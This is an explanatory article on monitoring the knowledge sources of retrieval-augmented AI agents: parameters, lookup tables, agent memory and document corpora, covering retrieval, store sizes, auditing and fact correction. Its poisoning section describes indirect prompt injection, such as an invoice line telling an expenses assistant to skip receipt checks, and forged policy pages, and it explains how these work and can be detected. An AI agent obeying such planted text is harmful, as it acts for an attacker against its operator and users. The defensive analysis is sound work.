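# Monitoring the knowledge sources of retrieval-augmented AI agents

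## What does an AI agent draw its knowledge from?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant text in an outside store and gives it to a language model before the model answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. On its own, a model can answer only from what it learned in training, but retrieval lets it also use sources such as a staff handbook, a medical database or this morning's news.

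Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected BART, a pre-trained model, to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and showed that they could replace the copy without changing the model. They listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same model who held each one, first with the 2016 Wikipedia and then with the 2018 one. With the copy from the matching year, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the copy from the wrong year, it named only 12% and 4%, respectively.

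An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as search, files and messages. An agent that reads a wrong document may then make a wrong payment. For example, a company might have an assistant that tells employees what they can spend and files their claims. The company has lowered its hotel limit from 200 euros a night to 150, but when an employee asks about a trip to Lisbon, the assistant replies that 200 is fine. The old figure could have come from any of four stores of knowledge.

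### The four stores

The parameters are the numbers inside a model that hold its learned knowledge. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well, and the facts it learns are spread across them. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the words "The Sun" without any document, it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*, so its parameters must have held the title. But nobody can look up a hotel limit in the parameters as they could in a spreadsheet. If the company once trained its model further on the old handbook, the parameters may still hold the 200. Even if it never did, the model may produce 200 because it is a plausible number for a hotel limit.

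Some recent models contain another internal store called a lookup module, a learned table from which the model fetches stored vectors (lists of numbers) as it reads. Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built one called Engram (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). According to *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use this design. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026), also has such a table.

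*Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) explains the Qwen4 version with the phrase "New York City". When the model reaches "City", it takes the last two tokens (words or pieces of words), "York City", and the last three, "New York City". A hash, a fixed calculation, turns each phrase into eight row numbers. The model fetches the sixteen rows and joins them into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and learned gates set how much of that vector passes into the rest of the computation.

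The table appears to hold a good share of the model's facts. Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in a trained model and ran their benchmarks again. By Kellogg's calculation from their figures, scores dropped by 56 to 71% on factual recall, compared with 7 to 19% on reading comprehension. These drops overstate what a model trained without the table would lack, because this model had learned to rely on it, but that reliance doesn't easily explain why factual recall fell so much more than reading comprehension. An auditor who has the model's files can work out which rows the model looks up for a given sentence, but the rows contain only numbers, and unrelated phrases can share a row because the table is finite.

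Agent memory consists of records that an agent writes to use later, such as an employee's preferred airline or a summary of last month's claims. These records are usually plain text, and they change while the agent works, without any training. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry information from one task to the next, that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because it scores higher in retrieval, and that nothing marks a stale record as expired. If the expenses assistant noted the 200-euro limit last spring, it may keep using that note long after the finance department has replaced the policy.

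The corpus is the collection of documents from which the agent can retrieve. It can be fixed, such as a folder of policies that the finance staff maintain, or the live web, where a page may change between two visits. Lewis and colleagues saw the use of raw text, which people can read and edit, as a key feature of their corpus.

| Store | Who can write to it | Can a person read it? | When it changes |
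|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The developer, through training; indirectly, anyone whose text ends up in the training data | No | When someone trains the model again |
| Lookup module | The developer, through training; anyone who holds the model's files, by editing rows | No, though software can trace which rows a phrase reaches | At training or at a direct edit |
| Agent memory | The agent; indirectly, its users and the authors of whatever it reads | Usually | During use |
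| Corpus, fixed collection | The staff who maintain it and anyone with upload rights | Yes | When someone adds, replaces or removes a document |
| Corpus, live web | Any site owner, and the public on pages open to them | Yes | At any moment, without notice |

These stores are less distinct than a table makes them look. *User as Engram* (2026) writes facts about individual users into rows of a lookup table, so the agent's memory takes the form of a lookup module. *记忆张量MemT 1.0发布并开源，长历史推理提速最高近4倍* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes MemT 1.0 as a model with an internal memory that takes in new information after every exchange. Such a store changes as often as an agent's notes but is no easier to read than parameters.

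The most important distinction for monitoring is whether a store lies inside or outside the model. Documents and written notes reach the model only through the prompt, the text it receives before it writes, and software can save an exact copy of every prompt. Parameters and lookup rows act inside the model and leave no such readable record. The stores also differ greatly in size, which affects how much of each one a person could check.

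### From document to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to answer into six stages. Dividing it into nine makes it easier to see where the old hotel limit can pass unnoticed.

First, software collects documents from shared drives, intranet pages or websites. If last year's handbook is still in the folder, the software collects the old limit along with the current one. Parsing then turns each PDF, web page or slide deck into plain text. This often removes the layout, so a crossed-out number can come through as an ordinary one. Parsing can also extract text that no human reader would see on the page, and Xu and colleagues include an attack that hides its payload at this step.

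The system next splits each document into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, which gave them 21 million. A cut can easily separate the sentence about 200 euros from the line at the top of the page that limits the policy to last year, and in the chunk the policy then appears to be still in force.

An encoder, a small language model, now turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Two policy sentences that differ only in the figures 200 and 150 will get very similar embeddings, because they are about the same thing. The system stores the embeddings in an index, the data structure it will search later. The index is a copy, so if the finance department corrects the original file, the old chunk remains until someone reruns the earlier steps.

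When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding and looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie closest. In the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, the probability of chunk *z* for question *x* is proportional to exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)), where **d**(*z*) and **q**(*x*) are the two embeddings and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the products. The system kept the best five or ten chunks during training. Comparing a question with all 21 million chunks would take too long, so the index finds the top scores approximately. Older methods, which match words instead of embeddings, are still useful. One of them, BM25, beat the learned retriever on a fact-checking dataset full of names but lost on the other tasks. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

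Reranking is a slower second step in which another model reads the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks. Lewis and colleagues did not use reranking. On the fact-checking dataset, their top result came in 71% of cases from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence, and their top ten results included such an article in 90%. A good reranker can bring the first figure closer to the second by moving chunks from these articles to the top.

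Software then places the remaining chunks in the prompt, together with the question and the operator's standing instructions, and the model writes its answer. If the prompt contains both the chunk with 200 and the chunk with 150, the model has to choose between them, possibly with no date on either.

Agents usually search several times during a task, rather than doing the single lookup described so far. To file the Lisbon claim, the expenses assistant might search for the hotel limit, read that certain cities have exceptions, search for the list of cities, open a web page for an exchange rate, check its own notes on the employee and only then submit the form. Each result shapes the next query, so a bad chunk near the start can send the agent to the wrong documents even if none of the chunk's text appears in the final answer. The agent may also copy what it finds into its memory, where the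 text loses the file name and date that came with it. Anyone investigating afterwards needs the whole sequence of searches, because the last prompt may not contain the mistake.

### Four questions for a monitor

To explain why the assistant said 200, a monitor (a person or a program) needs to find out what the store contains, where that content came from, whether it is still valid, and whether it affected the answer.

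Good provenance (where a text came from, who wrote or changed it, and what has happened to it since) and accuracy go together less often than one might expect. An old handbook can pass a provenance check because the finance department wrote it, the right manager approved it, and nobody has changed it since, even though the limit it gives is out of date. A colleague's forum post may state the new limit correctly although nobody can establish which colleague wrote it.

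The last of the four is the easiest to forget. A document can be in the store, and even in the prompt, without affecting the answer. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents and some from the parameters, but the score alone doesn't show how many came from each. Likewise, an assistant that cites the handbook for its 200 euros might have given the same number without it. Finding out requires measuring influence, which is how much an answer changes when a given document is removed from the model's input.

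### Poisoning

Poisoning means placing text in a store so that an agent will retrieve it and answer or act wrongly. The outdated handbook in the example is not poisoning, because nobody put it there to mislead, but it does the same harm to the employee who books the 200-euro room.

Poisoned text can carry a false fact. For example, someone uploads a forged policy page with a limit of 400 euros, and the assistant retrieves it, reads it correctly and approves the claim, with every part of the system working as intended. The text can also carry an instruction to the assistant, such as a line in a hotel's invoice to skip the check for receipts. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's words act like part of the operator's prompt but arrive through a document rather than the chat window. It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions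 and the retrieved chunks as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text strictly prevents it from following instructions in the chunks.

A defender has to treat injected commands and false facts differently. An invoice should not contain instructions for software, so a filter can look for them, and a cautious operator can forbid the agent to take certain actions based on retrieved text alone. A false hotel limit looks like any other hotel limit, so detecting it requires the real policy or a trustworthy record of who wrote the page. A single document can contain both a command and a false fact, and Xu and colleagues class a document planted in the corpus as poisoning even when it carries a command.

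Agent memory makes either kind last longer. Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned record can enter memory during one ordinary conversation and take effect much later, when the attacker's session is over and the circumstances that might have raised suspicion are gone. Filtering the current prompt does not remove the record.

Researchers have written far more about tampering with the store than about protecting it. Of the 64 papers on attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 describe attacks that begin by tampering with the store before retrieval. Of the 56 papers on defences, 4 describe defences that work mainly at that point, by protecting the integrity of the store, checking provenance or cleaning up afterwards. Anyone who wants to check documents before an agent reads them therefore has relatively little published work to build on, though these counts don't show which defence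 works best.

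## How large is each store, and what does size cost?

A store's size partly determines how hard it is to check, but the four stores have no common unit of size. Researchers measure parameters in bits of knowledge, lookup modules in rows, agent memory in records, and a corpus in documents or tokens. A larger store usually lets an agent answer more questions, but it costs more to run and an auditor has more to read. A larger corpus can also make the right text harder to find.

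### Parameters

A model's file size is a poor measure of how much knowledge it stores. To measure stored knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities and employers, and wrote their biographies in ordinary English. Because the values were random, a model could get them only from memory, and they contained a known amount of information. Specifying one birth city out of 200, for example, takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The researchers then trained models of many sizes on the biographies and calculated from each model's performance how many bits it must have stored.

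Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits of facts, or 2 gigabytes. The model's file is eight times as large in the common format of 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though they guessed how much information those texts contain.

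Most facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. When each fact still appeared 100 times but seven eighths of the training text was junk, they stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Putting a marker similar to a web address in front of the useful text reduced that loss from twentyfold to twofold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. A string can be encoded in fewer bits with the help of a model that predicts some of its tokens, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised. The total grew with the number of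 strings until it reached a ceiling, which they call the model's capacity. This method includes partial information about strings that the model could not reproduce in full, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's figure concerns facts that a model can give in answer to a question.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test on random data. The three experiments would give 0.8, 2 and 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the 2-gigabyte figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

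Real models also need parameters to store facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameter count raised the share of correct answers by about the same amount. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have been catching up with large ones on reasoning tests. A model can reuse one method of reasoning for many questions, but it has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the year a provincial museum opened.

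How often a topic appears in the training data also matters. For scholarly references, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall depended on both model size and topic frequency, with larger models recalling rarer topics. One company's hotel limit is an extremely rare topic, so even a very large model is unlikely to recall it reliably. This is one argument for training models to keep such facts outside their parameters.

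### Lookup modules

A lookup module adds parameters but little computation. The input words alone determine which rows of the table the model needs, so software can keep the table in the computer's main memory and fetch those rows early, which saves scarce memory on the graphics chip. Cheng and colleagues attached an Engram table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, which reduced the model's speed by only 2.8%.

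They also looked for the best table size. Their models contained many sub-networks, called experts, and used only a few of them for each token. They removed some experts and used those parameters for table rows instead, keeping the total number of parameters and the amount of computation fixed. The models predicted best when the table took up 20 to 25% of the parameters that are not used on any given token, and did worse when its share was much larger or smaller.

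Adding a table improved the model's factual knowledge modestly. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a model with 26.7 billion parameters scored 48.8% without a table and 50.7% when 5.7 billion of those parameters were table rows. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters, while keeping the rest of the model the same size, raised the score to 51.8%. So although factual recall collapsed when Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the table had not necessarily given the model many new facts.

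In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) worked out how much of an ordinary model a table can replace, using a related design called Chorus. With a table about as large as the model, a 16-million-parameter model predicted text as well as a plain model 1.34 times its size. At 349 million parameters, the ratio fell to 1.16. Each table parameter replaced between 0.14 and 0.31 of an ordinary one. A 47-million-parameter model with tables that brought its total to more than a billion parameters predicted text worse than a plain model with 107 million. All these models are small and were trained on Polish texts printed before 1918, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

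Kocur's results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Kocur compared tables with ordinary parameters, which are used on every token, while Cheng and colleagues compared them with experts that would have been idle most of the time, which they removed. Table rows can replace mostly idle experts well, but they are a poor replacement for parameters in constant use.

Larger tables also need more training text. In *User as Engram*, the best of five table sizes had 51.2 million parameters, and the largest did worse because each row received too little training. With less text, smaller tables did best. In *Tensorizing Engram* (2026), adding more hashes, so that each phrase reaches more rows, improved results only modestly. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that such tables often fit only the model they were trained with, so an operator who changes models may have to repeat the training.

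Training can even leave a model making almost no use of its table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models whose table gates closed during training. Deleting 1.77 billion table parameters from the larger model barely changed its predictions. Vollmer, working alone, later discovered that the software had used a different training procedure from the one intended, so the procedure may be at fault rather than the design. Still, an auditor can't infer from a table's size alone how much the model uses it.

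### More documents or a larger model?

An operator can also keep the same model and give it more documents to search. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by dividing 264 million English web documents into 12 shards of about 22 million each. Five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, answered questions with one shard to search, then two, and so on up to all 12. The rest of the system stayed the same. It retrieved ten documents, cut them into chunks, reranked the chunks and gave the model the best eight.

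To compare documents with model size, they defined a catch-up measure, n\*. It is the smallest number of shards with which a model does at least as well as the next larger model does with one:

n\*(small → large) = min { n : P(n, small) ≥ P(1, large) }

Here P(n, x) is the score of model x with n shards. The researchers scored answers by exact match and by word overlap, and n\* is the lower of the two results. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 28.5% of questions exactly right with one shard and 32.3% with two. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.2% with one shard. The smaller model needed two shards to beat that, so n\* is 2.

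| Model catching up, by parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion with 1.7 billion | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7 billion with 4 billion | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 billion with 8 billion | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 billion with 14 billion | 2 | 2 | 1 |

For the larger models, two or three times as many documents made up for a model about half the size. The smallest needed six to ten times as many. (The 1 in the last row means that the 8-billion model had already caught up with a single shard.)

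The first shard helped far more than any later one. With one shard, models correctly answered 16 to 21% of the Natural Questions items they had got wrong without documents, depending on the model. The second shard added only 3 to 4 percentage points. Beyond about five shards, Ning and colleagues could not tell the gain from one more shard apart from chance.

They attribute the gains to coverage, the probability that at least one of the eight chunks contains the right answer. Enlarging the corpus raised coverage but hardly changed how well the models used the answers they were given. An operator should therefore check whether new documents contain answers that the old ones lack. For the expenses assistant, adding one missing policy page may help more than adding another 22 million web pages.

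Ning and colleagues caution that their web documents may overlap with the models' training data, and that the results may not apply to company documents outside that data. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, could test the effect of overlap because they trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. When a model searched documents from its own training data, retrieval still brought 72 to 92% of the gain it brought with new documents. Overlap is therefore unlikely to have produced most of Ning and colleagues' gains, and unseen documents might help more. But Singh and colleagues drew both sets from the same collection of web text, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for a company's files. They also found that the gains levelled off early. In the median case, retrieval reached 91% of its largest gain once the corpus held one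 token per model parameter.

Searching takes far less computation than running the model. Ning and colleagues estimate that it takes about 7 million arithmetic operations to search one shard and 1.7 trillion for the smallest model to write an answer. Their estimate leaves out the work of building the index. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such comparisons, argues more generally that a gain from a larger corpus does not by itself show a saving, because an operator also pays to index, store, serve and update the corpus.

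### Searching a growing company archive

Each shard that Ning and colleagues added could bring new answers. A company's archive often grows differently, as chat threads and old drafts pile up around the few documents that matter. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of growth with 500 questions and an invented company's archive of 511,959 documents. The smallest version had 1,144 documents, including all those needed to answer the questions and several hundred decoys. Many of the decoys gave the wrong version, date or decision, like last year's handbook with its 200-euro limit. The researchers then added the other documents in 27 steps, keeping the questions, the right documents and the decoys the same.

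The study compared BM25 and embedding search with graph methods and a file-browsing agent. Graph methods first extract names and relationships from every document and link them in a network. The file-browsing agent has no index. It lists folders, searches for words and opens files until it has an answer. Qwen3.6-27B wrote the answers for every approach. The scores below, out of 100, combine correctness and completeness.

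| Documents in the archive | BM25 | File-browsing agent | Embedding search | Best graph method (HippoRAG 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 | 53.8 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 | Not built |

BM25 overtook the agent when the archive reached around 10 million tokens, or roughly 8,000 documents, and stayed ahead at larger sizes. Even in the smallest archive, the agent used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for BM25.

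The agent was weak at finding documents. In a sample of 150 questions on the full archive, it found at least one relevant document for only 39% of them, compared with 72% for BM25. When it did find one, its answers were better than those based on BM25 alone. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the folders with BM25 as the agent's search tool. On the same 150 questions, the agent's score rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for BM25 without an agent, and it used about a ninth of the tokens.

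Most graph methods needed too much computing to build a store at this scale. One of them, LightRAG, did not finish processing even 2,826 documents with the computing available. Based on how much it had used by then, Wang and colleagues estimate that the full archive would take one machine about four years.

These rankings depend on the test. The questions contained many exact names and terms, which suit BM25. The decoys were also similar in meaning to the right documents, which hurts embedding search. When the researchers reworded the questions for the smallest archive, BM25 scored 63.9, the agent scored 73.3, and embedding search still came last with 51.8. The embedding model was small, and a better one might narrow the gap.

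The decline in scores from the top to the bottom of the table depends less on the choice of method. BM25 lost a third of its score even though every document it needed was still in the archive. If a company's archive is full of material that nobody uses, removing some of it could improve the answers and leave less to audit.

### What an auditor should count

An auditor can judge from the number of documents how much there is to read, but not how many people could have planted something. Wang and colleagues' half a million documents come from nine sources, including wiki pages, chat, email, support tickets and customer records. In a real company, anyone who knows an employee's address can add to the email, and a customer can open a ticket. An auditor should list the sources and find out how many people, including outsiders, can write to each. A million documents from four editors may be easier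 to vouch for than a thousand pages that the public can edit. Nobody can count the writers on the live web, although agents doing research there mostly use a small number of pages.

The amount an auditor would have to read varies as much as the number of writers. An agent's own notes may be short enough to read in full, since a thousand 50-word notes are about as long as a short novel. Parameters and lookup rows can't be read as text, so an auditor can only sample their contents by asking the model questions, as Li did. Wang and colleagues' archive is readable, but it holds 600 million tokens, or about 450 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 30,000 hours to read it, or 15 years of full-time work.

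Checking a random sample is a shortcut that works well for common faults. In that archive, 7.7% of the documents are misfiled or are near-copies with outdated facts. A random sample of 38 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.923³⁸, or about 0.05.

Poisoning is much harder to catch this way because an attacker may need only a handful of documents. Wang and colleagues' system, for instance, gave the model five chunks per question, so five poisoned documents that ranked high enough could supply everything the model read on a topic.

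Suppose that 5 documents in a corpus of a million are bad, and an auditor reads a random fraction f of the corpus. The sample misses any one bad document with probability 1 − f and all five with probability of about (1 − f)⁵. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the probability of missing them all has to be 5%:

(1 − f)⁵ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The auditor has to read about 450,000 documents, which would take 15,000 hours at two minutes each. Reading 6% of the corpus would be enough if it contained 50 bad documents, but the auditor would have to read 95% if it contained only one.

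The reader must also recognise a bad document on reading it. If a reader recognises each one with probability r, independently of the others, a 95% chance of catching at least one of five requires (1 − rf)⁵ = 0.05, where f is the fraction of the corpus read. A reader who recognises half of them must read 90% of the corpus. If r is below 0.45, as it could easily be for a forged policy page, even reading every document gives less than a 95% chance.

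Knowing who can write to each source reduces the number of documents to check. If only 20,000 of the million documents came through channels open to outsiders, and the auditor has good reason to trust the rest, the 45% applies only to those 20,000, which leaves 9,000 documents. At two minutes each, they take 300 hours instead of 15,000. But the auditor can set the other 980,000 aside only with a reliable record of how each document entered the corpus.

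## How is a fact corrected or removed?

When the finance department lowers the hotel limit from 200 euros to 150, it may need to change only one page of the handbook. But the expenses assistant may hold the old figure in its parameters, in several copies of that page and in its own notes, and each of these needs a different repair. A correction has worked if the assistant now gives 150 as the limit and acts on it. Removal is harder to confirm, because the assistant must never produce the old fact, whatever anyone asks.

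### Retraining and editing the parameters

A developer could retrain the model on text that contains only the new limit, but *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) notes that full retraining is usually far too expensive for updating individual facts. Fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on the new page, is cheaper but can damage unrelated knowledge.

Model editing tries to change one fact by altering a small part of the model. The best-known method, ROME, dates from 2022. As *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains, ROME treats a layer of the network as a memory that links keys to values. In the hotel example, the key *k* is the vector that reaches the layer once the model has read the words "the company's hotel limit". The layer multiplies it by a matrix *W*, and the result steers the model towards 200. To steer it towards 150 instead,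 the editor works out the value *v* that the layer should produce and adds a correction to the matrix. In its simplest form, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by *k* gives *v*. For any other input *x*, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k), which is zero only if *x* is perpendicular to *k*. The vector for "the company's meal allowance" probably resembles the one for the hotel limit, so the edit may also change the answer about meals. ROME reduces this side effect by taking the layer's usual inputs into account, but does not eliminate it. Its successor MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers.

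Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, judge an edit by four properties. Reliability means the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation means it also gives that answer when the question is worded differently. Locality means unrelated answers, such as the meal allowance, stay the same. Portability means the model can reason with the new fact, for example by refusing a room at 180 euros.

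Early studies reported success rates of about 96%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a rate of only 38.5% in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, when they used editing to correct answers that a model had actually got wrong. They traced much of the difference to how earlier researchers had tested their edits. As the model generated each word of its answer, the test software supplied the correct preceding words, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. The software also cut the output to the length of the right answer, which hid any later errors. Without this help, and after 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

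Ren and colleagues also made long series of edits. The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. AlphaEdit is a newer relative of ROME. SCR does not change the model. It stores corrections as text and retrieves the relevant ones into the prompt.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
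| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit's edits roughly halved the model's locality score, which was only 15.5 before editing. SCR left that score unchanged and did far better than AlphaEdit on every other measure. But SCR is slower, because the system has to search and the model has to process a longer prompt for every question, while an edited model runs as fast as before.

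Ren and colleagues think that edits do so much damage because a model's internal vectors vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure the disturbance in direction *k* as

R_k = √n · |c_k| / σ_k

where c_k is the distance the edit moves the vector in that direction and σ_k/√n is the usual size of the signal there, measured over n examples. If the signal is usually around 0.001, an edit that moves it by 0.01 produces a disturbance ten times as large as the signal itself. Larger disturbances went with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, but AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship. Ren and colleagues themselves call the theory a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

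Even after a successful edit, a model may not use the new fact in its reasoning. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes models that can name a new prime minister but fail to apply the change when asked about the prime minister's party. Ren and colleagues saw reasoning models start from the edited fact and then reason their way back to the old one. An edited expenses assistant might therefore quote the 150-euro limit and still approve a 180-euro room.

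Newer editing methods preserve the model's general abilities better. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), a model kept most of its performance on language-understanding tests through 20,877 edits, whereas with older methods its scores fell to nearly zero within about 4,000. *More Edits, More Stable* found that several durable methods share a normalisation step, and that performance collapsed immediately without it. But a model can remain fluent after 20,000 edits and still be unable to reason with the new facts, so these results don't yet show that editing is a good way to keep a model up to date on a company's policies.

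Software can overwrite the rows that a phrase maps to in a lookup module, but this can also affect other facts that share those rows. Qwen4 picks its rows from only two or three tokens, so the rows for "hotel limit is" would be used for every company's hotel limit.

### Unlearning

Sometimes a fact has to be removed without a replacement, for example when a model has memorised someone's home address. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes machine unlearning as removing selected knowledge without significantly harming the model's performance on everything else. Developers often do this by training the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. Unlearning would not help much with the hotel limit, because it would not teach the model the number 150, and 200 would still be a plausible guess.

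Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. To save memory, operators often store each parameter in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. Suppose these values lie 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.31 to 0.33. Compression rounds both numbers to 0.3, so the change disappears. According to *QUAIL* (2026), more than 99.9% of parameters fell into the same rounding interval before and after standard unlearning, and in some settings compression restored over 80% of the forgotten knowledge.

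*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Compressing the model to 8 bits did no harm, but compressing it to 4 bits restored forgotten content, and no method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. A method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) holds up better. After 4-bit compression, its score for remaining knowledge rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on a set of news articles, but fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on a set of books. An auditor should therefore test the compressed model that people will use, since the full-size version may pass a test that the compressed one fails.

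### Replacing a document and its copies

Correcting a document is much simpler, at least at first. The finance department replaces the handbook page, and software reruns the steps from parsing to indexing. The software must also delete the old chunks. If the old page produced five chunks and the new one produces four, a program that overwrites them one by one will leave the fifth old chunk in place. Storing a document number and a version with every chunk makes such leftovers easy to find.

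The old figure can also remain outside the index. If the system saves answers to common questions, it may return a saved answer of "200 euros" without searching. A travel guide that a model compiled from the handbook last year will contain the old limit until someone compiles it again. Each saved answer or summary therefore needs a record of its source documents, or nobody will know which answers and summaries to replace.

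Some systems save the internal state that a model builds while reading a document, so that the model does not have to read the document again. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested ways to correct these saved states, which it calls cartridges, using patient records in which facts had changed. Once many updates had accumulated, it worked best to leave the state unchanged, retrieve the relevant update and put it in the prompt. In these tests, the search always ranked the correct update first, which may not happen in a real system.

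Deleting a chunk from the index may not erase it either. Many indexes link each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links from one embedding to the next. Removing an embedding would break some of the links, so the database often just marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500 of them. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but all of their embeddings were still in ChromaDB's files. The index type they tested in FAISS, a search library from Meta, has no delete function. The files of a third system, Weaviate, grew after the deletion.

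Software can turn an embedding back into approximate text. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. The same software recovered almost nothing from notes about real intensive-care patients. They propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion, which also makes older backups unreadable if they were encrypted with that key. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and an ordinary database deletion may leave one on the disk.

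A deleted record can also affect searches that no longer return it. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that deleting a record changed which other texts the system retrieved, more than deleting other records from the same cluster did. Connections that the index had formed around the record remained. The effect persisted under every remedy tested. This hardly matters for the hotel limit as long as the search returns the current page. It matters more for someone who has asked a company to erase their data, because the record's absence from search results does not show that every trace is gone.

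### What an outdated passage does to an answer

If one old chunk still reaches the prompt, the model may follow it even on a question it can answer correctly without a document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. They asked models each question without a document, kept the questions a model answered correctly, and asked those again with one outdated document in the prompt. Nobody had planted these documents, so they are not poisoning in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

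An outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt did not tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These percentages come from only 53 and 51 questions. Stronger models were also vulnerable. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. The documents were very short, usually a year and a recommendation, and a full handbook page might offer more clues that it was out of date.

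A date on the document helped little. Ahmed and colleagues gave four models the same old guidance twice, first stating a current date when it was still valid and then a later one when it was not. The models changed their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

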